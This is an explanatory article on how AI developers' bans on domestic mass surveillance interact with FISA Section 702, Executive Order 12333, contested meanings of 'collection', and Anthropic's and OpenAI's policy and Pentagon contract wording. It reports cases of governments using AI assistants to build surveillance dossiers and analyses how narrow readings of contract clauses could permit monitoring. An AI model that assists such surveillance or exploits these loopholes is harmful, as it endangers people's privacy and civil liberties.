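# How an AI developer can write and enforce a ban on domestic mass surveillance when the law's own terms are disputed

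## Why is it hard to say what a ban on mass surveillance forbids?

Several companies that build AI models forbid customers to use them for mass domestic surveillance, which roughly means watching large numbers of people inside one's own country. The ban is usually in the developer's usage policy, its published rules on what customers may do with its models. In the United States, those customers include intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War. These agencies work under laws that give words like "surveillance", "collection" and "search" technical meanings, and lawyers have argued over those meanings for decades. A developer's ban on "mass surveillance" is open to the same disputes.

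Suppose an analyst at a US intelligence agency has a list of 300 Americans' names, email addresses and phone numbers. The agency has connected a language model to its databases. The analyst gives the model the list and asks for a one-page summary of everything the agency already holds on each person. The model searches the databases, reads the results and writes 300 pages. Nobody taps a phone, and no new information about anyone enters the agency's files.

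An agency lawyer could well say that this isn't surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the main US statute on the subject, defines "electronic surveillance" by the use of a device to acquire information. Here the information was acquired months or years ago. Suppose the agency was targeting foreigners at the time, under rules a court had approved. On this view, the analyst is just doing an analyst's job by reading the files.

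A civil liberties lawyer would strongly object to that answer, because the government has picked out 300 Americans and gone through their private messages without a judge reviewing any of the names. Critics call this a backdoor search because the agency can read an American's messages without the warrant it would have needed to collect them directly.

The developer's own staff might take yet another view. They may not much care when the data came in, but want to know whether 300 people amount to a "mass", or why the analyst chose these 300, since a list of people whom a foreign hit squad is hunting is rather different from a list of people who went to a protest. They can't work out which of these things matters from a one-sentence policy.

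They can't look to a regulator for the answer either, because a usage policy binds customers by contract. The customer accepts the policy as a condition of access, and the developer can cut off a customer who breaks it or, in principle, sue. The developer can therefore forbid things that are legal, which is much of the reason to have a policy. But a large customer can negotiate, and a government contract may replace or change the public rules, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed.

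A lawfulness clause is a ban that forbids only what existing law already forbids. It spares the developer from having to define anything, but it can be no clearer than the law behind it, which is made up of many separate rules.

### The warrant rule and its gaps

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Officers who want to search a house or tap a phone ordinarily need a warrant. To get one, they must show a judge that they have probable cause, meaning good factual grounds, and the warrant must describe what they are looking for. Courts have made many exceptions, and two gaps matter a great deal for intelligence work. In 1972 the Supreme Court required warrants for wiretaps against purely domestic threats but expressly declined to rule on surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. In 1990 it held that the amendment did not cover a search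 of a foreigner's homes in Mexico. So when an American emails a foreigner in Cyprus, the American has Fourth Amendment rights, but the foreigner generally has no Fourth Amendment claim against an American wiretap.

Congress passed FISA partly to settle the question the Court had left open and partly in response to scandal. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts that a Senate investigation, the Church Committee, had found that the executive branch consistently watched Americans because of their political views. Under the original FISA procedure, the government must show probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the phone line or account in question. It makes that case to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), a panel of eleven federal judges chosen by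 the Chief Justice. The court sits mostly in secret and usually hears only from the government, though it can ask outside lawyers for their views.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration bypassed this procedure, which it thought too burdensome, and collected telecommunications data in bulk under its own legal theories. The press exposed the programme in 2005. The dispute that followed shows how much depends on who decides whether a target qualifies. In January 2007 the FISC approved a version in which the government itself judged whether someone on the line had links to Al Qaeda. At renewal in May, the court insisted on making that judgement itself for each target. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap". Congress passed a stopgap law that August and then, in July 2008, Section 702 of FISA, which lets agencies obtain the communications of foreigners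 abroad from US companies without an individual warrant for each person.

FISA mostly concerns collection inside the United States. Much of what American agencies collect overseas falls under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents have amended. No court approves this collection in advance. The order requires each agency to follow procedures, approved by the Attorney General, for collecting, keeping and sharing information about US persons. A "US person" is mainly a citizen or lawful permanent resident, wherever that person is. Anyone who reads only FISA will therefore miss many of the ways an American's message can end up in a government database.

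The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (the oversight board) is a five-seat federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Its members can read classified material and publish what they find, but they cannot order an agency to do anything. The board's 2014 and 2023 reports are among the fullest public accounts of how Section 702 works, and Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) relies on the 2023 report to describe it. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

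### One email, from inbox to intelligence report

An example helps explain how Section 702 works. Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) suspects that Viktor, a Bulgarian shipping broker in Cyprus, is helping someone buy missile parts. He uses an American email service. Dana, who handles insurance claims in Ohio and knows nothing about missiles, emails him about a damaged container. She apologises for her slow reply, explaining that her husband has just had heart surgery.

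The process starts with a certification, which the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence draw up once a year. It sets out what kinds of foreign intelligence the agencies want and the rules they will follow to choose targets and to handle and search the data. The FISC checks these rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It can order the government to fix them, or it can approve the certification for up to a year. The judges approve the rules without ever seeing Viktor's name.

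The NSA chooses Viktor as a target. Its analyst must reasonably believe that he is not a US person and is outside the United States, and must expect to get foreign intelligence from him. Foreign intelligence covers weapons proliferation, terrorism, foreign spying and, since 2024, the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths. The analyst does not need probable cause, and Viktor need not have done anything wrong. His email address becomes the selector, the term used to pick out his communications. The anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's estimate of 349,823 such targets for 2025. The statute forbids the agencies to target Dana this way, or to target Viktor as a pretext for reading Dana's communications.

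Next the government sends the email company an order, which the statute calls a directive. The company can challenge it before the FISC. If it refuses to comply with a valid directive, it faces fines of $250,000 a day or more, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group that wants the law reformed. In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies subject to these orders to include most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places like restaurants and private homes. An AI developer that stores its users' conversations might well qualify. If so, the government could demand a foreign target's chats from it, and the developer's rules for its customers would not affect that demand.

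The email company hands over messages to and from Viktor's address, including Dana's. This is called incidental collection, because the agency obtained her words through her contact with the target. The agencies know that foreigners write to Americans, and the system is designed to pick up both sides of the exchange. Collection by mistake is called inadvertent collection instead, as would happen if Viktor turned out to hold a green card. The NSA once also collected messages that mentioned a selector but were not to or from the target. Congress banned that practice under Section 702 outright in 2024.

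Dana's email is now in storage. In a June 2026 Techdirt article, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, writes that the NSA gives other agencies, including the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), access to "massive databases." The FBI receives only part of the total, but that is still a lot of mail. The public versions of the rules generally allow the agencies to keep unreviewed messages for about five years.

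Minimization is supposed to protect Dana in the meantime. These court-approved rules govern how long the agencies keep data about US persons, who sees it and how they share it. An analyst who opens Dana's email and recognises that it has no intelligence value should delete it, but the oversight board reported in 2014 that this duty rarely led to deletion. That isn't very surprising, because an analyst can seldom be certain that a detail about a shipping container will never matter.

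The next step is the query, a search of data that the agency already holds. An NSA analyst who searches for Viktor's address will see Dana's email, including its mention of surgery, and this is considered normal. An FBI agent who searches for Dana's address is making a US-person query, which has stricter rules. The agent must normally get approval first from a supervisor or a lawyer, or from the FBI's Deputy Director if Dana is a journalist or a candidate for office. With narrow exceptions, the agent may not use her name in a search aimed solely at finding evidence of a crime. No judge is involved in any of this, which is why members of Congress spent part of 2026 fighting over whether to require a warrant.

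The analyst with the list of 300 is working at the query step, and a recent dispute suggests that the case is plausible. *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026) relays WIRED's account of a ruling that remains secret. According to that account, in March 2026 the FISC objected to search filters that let analysts pull Americans' messages out of the intercepted data without the approvals, written justifications or records that the law requires. The court still approved another year of surveillance. If the account is right, the government and the court have recently disagreed about which rules apply when software picks out Americans from stored data. A model that runs 300 searches in a minute would make that question much more urgent.

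The last step is sharing. If an analyst writes a report on Viktor's shipments, Dana will normally appear in it as "a US person". An official who reads the report can ask for her name and get it if it is needed to understand the intelligence. Evidence of a crime can go to law enforcement. Her husband's operation should not appear in any report, though the email that mentions it may stay in the database for years.

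A language model could help choose surveillance targets, but its more obvious jobs are translating, searching, summarising and drafting reports, all of which happen after the data has been collected. A collection clause, which bans gathering data, would therefore miss the 300 summaries, while a use clause, which restricts what the model does with data about people, would cover them. The use clause might also cover a request to summarise Viktor's inbox, since the inbox contains information about Dana too. Intelligence agencies routinely do that kind of work, and most people who want a ban on mass surveillance probably don't mean to stop it.

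The legal rules also depend on how the email was collected. Suppose the NSA had copied the same email from a cable off the coast of Cyprus, with no American company involved. Executive Order 12333 would then govern the collection, the FISC would not have approved it, and Section 702's limits on FBI queries would not apply. Dana's words and the model's summary of them would be the same. A developer that wanted to forbid the summary in one case and allow it in the other would have to know where each file came from, and the model may not have that information.

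### What the lapse of June 2026 changed

Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, and on 12 June 2026 it lapsed for the first time since Congress created it. It had been due to end on 20 April, but Congress extended it to 30 April and then, in a short bill, to 12 June (Congressional Record, 2026). In the second week of June, both chambers tried several times to extend it again, failed, and left Washington (McDaniel, 2026). Much of the Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to run the intelligence community temporarily.

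The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the collection continued after the lapse because of transition rules in the 2008 law. The lapse repealed all of FISA's Title VII, which includes Section 702 and the sections on targeting Americans abroad. Under the transition rules, however, any order, authorisation or directive already in force remains in force until it expires. The FISC can still supervise them, and companies that comply are still protected from lawsuits. According to the Brennan Center, the court approved the current certifications on 17 March 2026, so the collection can run until 17 March 2027.

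Some supporters of renewal had warned that the programme would "go dark" in June because companies would stop cooperating. The Brennan Center had a reason to play this down, since it did not want Congress to panic and extend the programme without reforms. But the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress and takes no side, reads the transition rules in much the same way, and there is a precedent. In 2008, after the stopgap law had expired, Yahoo refused to comply with a directive issued under it. The FISC ruled that the directive was still valid and ordered Yahoo to comply. Companies can still bring challenges, but their case would be weak.

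After March, without a new law, the government would generally have to return to the original FISA procedure and show the FISC probable cause for each target separately. It's hard to see how it could do that for some 350,000 people, many of whom are presumably not agents of any foreign power. Two senior Republican senators have already asked the administration to look for other methods and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order that would fill the gap. The repeal did not itself require the agencies to delete the messages they already hold, and the transition rules that the Congressional Research Service describes deal with continuing orders and directives.

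The government would much prefer that Congress renew Section 702, and in November 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the Director of the CIA wrote to Congress to ask for this. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described to Politico the plan under discussion, which is to put the renewal in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act before the newly elected Congress sits, because he expects it to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose a renewal in this session without major reforms (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).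 On 18 November negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include Section 702. On 4 December the bill's text was still unpublished but expected within days (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

The FISC's March opinion is still secret. The government has said publicly that officials review such rulings for release within 180 days, a period that ended on 13 September. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) treats the lapse of that period as a missed legal deadline. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide misconduct. On 24 November, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, sued to obtain the opinion.

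A lawfulness clause therefore does not spare a developer from having to define its terms. The developer could not say with confidence whether the analyst's 300 searches were lawful, because it cannot read the most recent ruling on how agencies search Americans' messages. And if Congress does nothing before 17 March 2027, the legal basis for the whole programme will change without any change to the ban's wording.

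## What do AI companies' rules on surveillance say now?

Two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published enough of their wording for an outsider to test it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its surveillance rules in a public usage policy that forbids a great deal but lets government contracts permit some of it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published parts of its contract with the Pentagon. The contract takes nearly the opposite approach, permitting everything lawful and then ruling some things out.

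### Anthropic's public policy

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026. Its main surveillance rule forbids users to "target or track a person or their property" without that person's consent. The rule covers monitoring someone's physical location, biometrics (bodily measurements such as a face scan), movements, online activities, communications or associations. It applies to live monitoring, monitoring over time, and tracking "through analysis of previously collected data".

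That last phrase means the age of the files on the 300 Americans on the analyst's list makes no difference, so the agency's lawyer couldn't rely on the argument that reading old files isn't surveillance. The lawyer would have to argue instead that summarising someone's file once doesn't "track" them. That argument has some merit, and Anthropic defines neither "target" nor "track". Still, picking out 300 people by name and going through their messages looks a lot like targeting them.

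Anthropic's public rule is much broader than a ban on mass domestic surveillance. It contains neither "mass" nor "domestic", so it applies even to the surveillance of one person, wherever that person lives. Viktor, the shipping broker in Cyprus, never agreed to let anyone monitor his email, so the rule protects him as much as it protects Dana in Ohio. It also covers a jealous husband who uploads his wife's location history.

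A separate rule covers people who make the tools. Users may not "build, improve, or enhance the surveillance capabilities" of systems designed for the banned uses. A contractor who has Claude write software for tracking people through phone records would break this rule even if Claude never saw the records. But because the rule is limited to systems "designed" for those uses, a programmer who speeds up an ordinary database that a spy agency later buys has probably not broken it.

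Another rule forbids compiling dossiers on people "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". The 300 one-page summaries are dossiers by any normal standard, so whether the rule forbids them depends on the analyst's purpose. But one of the forbidden purposes is to "surveil", so applying the rule still requires deciding what counts as surveillance.

Police may not use Claude for "monitoring in law enforcement investigations" or to suggest whom to investigate, charge or arrest. The rules make no exception for officers who have a warrant.

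The policy has some exceptions, but none for intelligence agencies. It allows tracking that people have agreed to, as when a bank screens an account for fraud or a user opts in to an app. Anthropic also allows aggregated or anonymised analysis, content moderation, authorised security research, journalism, and legal research by police and courts, as long as nobody uses these for a banned purpose. A city could presumably ask Claude to count how many phones were near a protest each hour, but it could not ask Claude to track those phones to their owners' homes.

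They may get one by contract instead. In the policy, Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with some government customers that tailor the restrictions to "that customer's public mission and legal authorities", if it judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate to limit the harm. Every rule above is therefore a default that Anthropic can relax for a government customer. The company has said that it may let carefully selected agencies do lawful foreign intelligence analysis while keeping its restrictions on domestic surveillance. An agency with such a contract could presumably have Claude read Viktor's inbox. Whether it could also ask for a summary of what Dana wrote would depend on the contract's wording, which is hard to predict from the public policy.

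Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids using agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with other software, to monitor people's online activities "without notification or consent". A loose reading would let an employer watch its staff's browsing after notifying them, even if they didn't agree. The usage policy, however, requires consent. Its stricter wording should apply, because Anthropic presented the guidance in 2025 as a supplement that does not replace the policy.

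### How Anthropic's wording changed

An early version of Anthropic's policy barred "searching for or gathering information" on people in order to track, target or report on their identity. By June 2024, the company's *Usage Policy* (2024) instead forbade users to target or track someone's "physical location, emotional state, or communication" without consent. It also banned nearly all official law enforcement uses, with exceptions for analysing data to find missing people and for back-office work such as summarising documents. The 2024 policy already contained the provision on government contracts, in the same words.

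The next major revision took effect in September 2025 and dropped that list of police exceptions. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that the exceptions had made it hard to tell which uses were allowed, and that the new wording did not change what was allowed. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* cites a report by the news site Semafor that Anthropic's policy had caused problems for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. One administration official complained that Anthropic was making a moral judgement about how police do their work.

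The tracking rule in the 2025 version listed only location, emotional state and communication. The November 2026 version added biometrics, movements, online activities, associations and property. It dropped emotional state, which is covered by a separate rule on emotion recognition. It also added the words about previously collected data, which the German trade writer Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, singles out as a new emphasis.

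Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the revisions as clarifications of existing rules. This one may well be a clarification, since "track a person's communication" could always have included reading their old emails. But the old text left room to distinguish gathering messages from reading them, and customers whose lawyers relied on that distinction can no longer make that argument.

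The 2024 policy expressly allowed police to use Claude to help find missing people, including victims of human trafficking. The 2026 list of exceptions doesn't include this use, and a missing child can't consent to a search of her phone's location history. Police could cite Anthropic's 2025 assurance that permitted analytical uses would stay permitted, but the plain wording of the current policy appears to forbid that search, a result that probably no one at Anthropic wants.

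Anthropic has also changed its enforcement rules. It used to reserve the right to act if it learned of a violation (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). Now it can act if it suspects one, and a warning is among the possible responses. This power is useful against a customer whose work is secret, since Anthropic may never get proof.

Anthropic attributes parts of the update to misuse over the previous year, which it described in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) gives several examples. In Mali, a single consultant working for the national security authorities used Claude to create a system that took data from mobile phone operators and built dossiers on people. In China, one office did religious affairs intelligence work that had needed many teams of analysts,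 using an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Much of what the model contributed in these cases was analysis and software, so a rule limited to gathering data would not have covered a good deal of it.

### Amodei's line on mass surveillance

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives a narrower account of what Anthropic would refuse the US government. The Pentagon was demanding that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. On 26 February 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected that demand for two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. He wrote that neither had ever been part of Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon.

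Amodei writes that Anthropic supports "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", but that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values". He concedes that some of this surveillance may be legal, but argues that this is only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. For example, he says, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a powerful model could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for huge numbers of people.

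So Amodei could not have accepted a lawfulness clause, because a promise to obey the law would still allow anything he objects to that is legal.

Amodei supports counterintelligence, the work of catching foreign spies. Much of it happens inside the United States, and some of the suspects are Americans, so he accepts some domestic surveillance and his objection must be to the mass kind. He doesn't say how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as mass. He also doesn't address cases like Dana's, in which the government got her email through lawful foreign intelligence work. One could cite his statement to support letting a model summarise her email, as part of a mission he supports, or to oppose it if the model does the same for enough other Americans.

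This statement is probably a better guide than Anthropic's public policy to what the company wanted from the Pentagon. The public policy would stop an agency from tracking even one foreign suspect, while Amodei was asking for two exceptions to otherwise generous terms.

### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the day after Amodei's statement. On 28 February it published extracts from it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines", the first of which was a ban on mass domestic surveillance.

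The contract's opening clause lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. This gives the Department an express right to any lawful use, so OpenAI needs another clause to prohibit a particular one. Most usage policies only list what a customer can't do.

People disagree about what this permits. Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI’s deal with the Department of Defense* infers that the government considers domestic mass surveillance legal in some cases, and therefore permissible. OpenAI reports that the Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Department's lawyers could define mass surveillance narrowly enough to sincerely call it illegal while defending programmes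 that Amodei would call mass surveillance.

The clause on intelligence work requires any handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and the Department's own directives. The government already had to follow all of these, but breaking the law would now also breach the contract, and OpenAI could end the deal over it. The contract does not forbid any surveillance that those rules allow.

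The contract then bars "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities". This was the closest the February text came to banning domestic surveillance, and it is very weak. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that almost any constraint would make monitoring no longer "unconstrained". If the analyst with 300 names needs a supervisor's approval and has to log each search, those requirements are constraints. *Transformer* also argues that "private information" may not cover data the government can buy, because the Defense Intelligence Agency believes it needs no warrant for such data.

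The end of the sentence is less clear, because the grammar allows two readings of "as consistent with these authorities." The phrase could mean that the listed laws determine which monitoring counts as unconstrained, in which case the ban covers only what was already illegal. It could also mean that the parties think a real ban on unconstrained monitoring is consistent with those laws.

Critics quickly noticed the reference to Executive Order 12333. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) quotes Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, who wrote that the deal "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance". He argued that the NSA uses that order to tap lines outside the United States and picks up Americans' messages there. According to TechYes, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the Pentagon had not asked for help with that type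 of collection or analysis and that the agreement did not permit it. The February extracts do not appear to forbid it, however. The contract lists the order among the rules to follow, so an agency that follows the order complies with that part of the contract.

OpenAI apparently saw a problem too, and announced an amendment on 2 March. Under the new text, the Department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence states the Department's understanding that this bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal data.

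The new ban is a clear improvement. It does not contain the words "unconstrained" or "mass", so surveillance of one American could breach it. It also deals with purchased data. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites an Axios report that the original text mentioned only "private information", which did not stop the Department from using data from brokers. But the amendment also added "intentionally" and "deliberate", so an agency that sweeps up Americans' messages while targeting foreigners may not breach the ban.

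OpenAI added that the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Under that affirmation, an NSA analyst with a list of 300 names could not use the service for now. However, the affirmation is not in the contract language that OpenAI quotes, and it doesn't obviously cover an intelligence officer on the staff of an ordinary military command.

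The amendment begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", a phrase that could undo much of the rest. On a narrow reading, the Department promises only not to conduct domestic surveillance that the law forbids. On a broad reading, it promises to conduct none at all, and the phrase just notes that this promise fits with the law. The broad reading would bar the Department from using the model to monitor an American whom the FISC had found to be a foreign agent, an option the Pentagon probably didn't mean to give up.

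The sentence about purchased data counts against the narrow reading, on which the amendment forbids only what the law already forbids. Much of that buying is legal, as Amodei complained, so the narrow reading would leave the mention of purchases with very little effect. Courts generally try to read a contract so that each part has some effect. But the sentence explains "this limitation", meaning the sentence before it, which begins by referring to applicable laws. A government lawyer could therefore credibly defend the narrow reading.

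### Can the contract fix the law at its date?

A contract that relies this heavily on the law becomes weaker if the law is loosened. In the questions and answers it published with the contract, OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance laws and policies "as they exist today", so use of the models would still have to meet current standards even if the government later loosened them. A critic whom Fortune interviewed disagreed, and found nothing in the released text that would stop the policies from changing.

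The published wording better supports the critic's case. The contract gives a date for one document, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which it cites as "dtd 25 January 2023", so the drafters knew how to specify a version. They gave no version date for any of the surveillance rules. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the names of laws that Congress has amended many times, and nobody thinks the parties meant the original 1978 text, which did not contain Section 702. The contract also refers to "applicable" law and directives, which most naturally means those that apply when someone uses the system.

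Outsiders have little reason to assume that OpenAI's contract contains a better clause than those it published, because the company presented the extracts as the relevant language. Still, parties to a contract can agree to be bound by a law as it stood when they signed, even after its repeal, and unpublished clauses might do this. OpenAI's public explanation might also be some evidence of what the parties meant, though it comes from only one of them.

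Until Title VII of FISA lapsed in June 2026, it generally required the government to get an order from the FISC before targeting an American abroad. If the contract fixed the law as of February, the Department still owes OpenAI compliance with that requirement. If the contract instead follows current law, the requirement dropped out of it without OpenAI having a say.

The contract could settle most of this by referring to each law and directive as in force on 27 February 2026, attaching the texts, and adding that later changes may tighten the limits but not loosen them. Even then, the government's lawyers could reinterpret the same words, perhaps in a secret memo. TechYes also reports a related complaint about the deal from Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, who wrote that every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years came with a legal memo approving it.

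### Other companies and the five types of clause

OpenAI's policy for ordinary customers was worded differently from its Pentagon contract. In 2025 the policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", and Gizmodo pointed out that this might not cover monitoring that the law authorises. Google's general policy of December 2024 for its generative AI products barred tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and Microsoft's code of conduct for its business AI services had a similar rule on persistent tracking. xAI, the maker of Grok, issued a much less detailed policy in January 2025, telling users not to violate anyone's privacy.

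These public rules don't settle what a government customer may do, since a contract can replace them. According to Amodei, the Pentagon had said it would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use". OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI lab. A company that accepted either set of terms would have a lawfulness clause in its government contract, however strict its public policy was.

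The rules use five types of clause: lawfulness, collection, use, intent and scale. Intent clauses forbid only intentional or deliberate surveillance, and scale clauses apply only above some number of people or breadth of coverage. One text can combine several types, as OpenAI's does.

| Type | Published phrase | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness clause | "for all lawful purposes" | OpenAI's Pentagon contract, February 2026 |
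| Intent clause | "shall not be intentionally used" | OpenAI's amendment, March 2026 |
| Collection clause | "collect, solicit, or gain access without permission" | The privacy section of Anthropic's policy, on private information |
| Use clause | "through analysis of previously collected data" | The surveillance section of Anthropic's policy |
| Scale clause | "mass domestic surveillance" | OpenAI's red lines, but not its published contract clauses |

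Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's published contract language contains a workable rule about the scale of surveillance. Both companies use the word "mass" when they explain their principles to the public, but leave it out of their rules. Anthropic's public policy doesn't need a rule about scale, because tracking even one person breaches it. The lack of one matters more in a government contract that permits foreign intelligence work, which will always collect some Americans' messages. A developer that objects only to mass surveillance has to decide how many Americans a model may report on before the work becomes what it meant to forbid.

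## When does information count as "collected"?

If a developer forbids customers to use its model to collect Americans' private data, whoever enforces the ban has to decide when data counts as collected. In ordinary English, a man who copies his neighbour's letters and locks the copies in a drawer has collected them, even if he never reads them. US intelligence agencies have often used the word more narrowly, so for decades an agency could hold a large store of messages that it had not yet "collected" by its own definition.

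### Definitions at the Pentagon and the NSA

Many of the rules protecting Americans apply only once an agency has collected information. Executive Order 12333 uses the term repeatedly, but Lee, Perlin and Schottenfeld (2019) point out in *Gathering Intelligence* that the order never defines it. Agencies define it in internal manuals, and the definitions have differed between agencies and changed over time.

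From 1982 to 2016, the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, followed *DoD 5240.1-R* (1982). Under that rule, information counted as collected only when an employee of an intelligence unit received it for use in official duties. Electronic data counted as collected "only when it has been processed into intelligible form". So an agency could record an encrypted conversation and keep the recording for years, and under the rule it would not have collected anything until it broke the code.

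The Intercept (2014) quoted a handbook for intelligence staff that defined collection as "gathering, plus", where the "plus" was an affirmative act showing an intent to use or keep the information. The Federation of American Scientists concluded from this that the Pentagon did not consider intercepting a phone call to be collecting it.

The NSA also had its own directive on Americans' privacy, USSID 18. The 2011 version, *Legal Compliance and U.S. Persons Minimization Procedures*, defines collection as "intentional tasking or SELECTION of identified nonpublic communications" for processing intended to produce a report or a stored record. Selection means entering something like a phone number or email address into a computer's scan list to pick out matching messages. The directive uses "interception" for acquiring a message and making it readable. Under these definitions, the NSA could acquire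 and decode Dana's email without collecting it.

According to Lee and colleagues, this definition appears to require that someone read the data. The wording doesn't quite require that, since a computer can match a phone number without anyone looking at the result. The directive also uses "collection" inconsistently. An appendix on FISA wiretaps defines "acquisition" as "the collection by NSA through electronic means" of a communication, which only makes sense if "collection" there means taking in the message.

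In 2016 the Pentagon replaced its rule with a new manual, DoDM 5240.01, under which information counts as collected much earlier, "when it is received by a Defense Intelligence Component", whether or not the component keeps it. According to an announcement carried by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the Pentagon wanted its retention limits and deletion requirements to apply clearly and consistently. The CIA adopted a nearly identical definition in 2017.

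The NSA took longer, leaving its directive, USSID 18, unchanged in 2016. In January 2021 the Pentagon issued new rules for signals intelligence, *DoDM S-5240.01-A* (2021), which take their definition of collection from the 2016 manual. Kris (2021), in *The NSA's New SIGINT Annex*, explains that USSID 18 was still in force but ranked below the new rules and was being revised. In *Protection of Civil Liberties and Privacy of U.S. Person Information* (2022), the NSA tells its staff to comply with the 2016 manual, and by 2023 it was citing USSID 18 under a new title (NSA, 2023). The 2011 definition has therefore probably been dropped, or at least the Pentagon's overrides it where the two conflict.

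For some years, though, the NSA used both meanings at once. In March 2014 its general counsel, Rajesh De, told the oversight board that acquisition and collection were the same thing for Section 702 data, and that it was "incorrect" to think receiving data didn't count. But the agency's directive for work under Executive Order 12333 still defined collection in terms of selection.

### The telephone records programme

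The best-known dispute over the word was about phone records. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI ask the FISC for an order requiring a company to hand over business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Starting in May 2006, the court used it to order certain phone companies to give the NSA records of nearly all their customers' calls, every day. Each record showed which number had called which, when, and for how long. The records did not include names or what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years.

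Analysts had to begin every search with a "seed", a phone number that an authorised official had reasonable grounds to link to a particular terrorist group. Software then found every number that had been in contact with the seed, then every number in contact with those, and so on. The Pentagon's 2021 rules call this contact chaining. Analysts could go three steps, or "hops", from the seed until January 2014, when President Obama cut the limit to two.

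Three hops is a very long way. The oversight board illustrated this by supposing that each phone number has 75 contacts that the search hasn't already reached:

- One hop reaches 75 numbers.
- Two hops reach 75 × 75 = 5,625 more.
- Three hops reach 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 more.

In 2012 the NSA used about 300 seeds. Multiplying 300 by 421,875 gives roughly 127 million phone numbers. The true figure was presumably lower, because the same numbers turn up in many chains. With two hops instead of three, the same calculation gives only about 1.7 million.

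The board's assumption of 75 contacts may be too low. In 2015 Congress replaced the programme with one that left the records with the phone companies and allowed two hops. According to the government's transparency statistics for 2018, orders aimed at 11 targets brought in records involving about 19 million phone numbers, or around 1.8 million per target. That is more than 300 times the two-hop total under the board's assumption. One likely reason is that some numbers belong to businesses with thousands of callers.

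The results of each query also went into a separate database, the "corporate store", which analysts could search without a new finding of suspicion. Queries on a few hundred approved seed numbers could therefore make a large part of the country's phone records searchable in this way.

In the ordinary sense of the word, the NSA had "collected" everyone's records. On 12 March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." When Wyden pressed him, he added, "Not wittingly."

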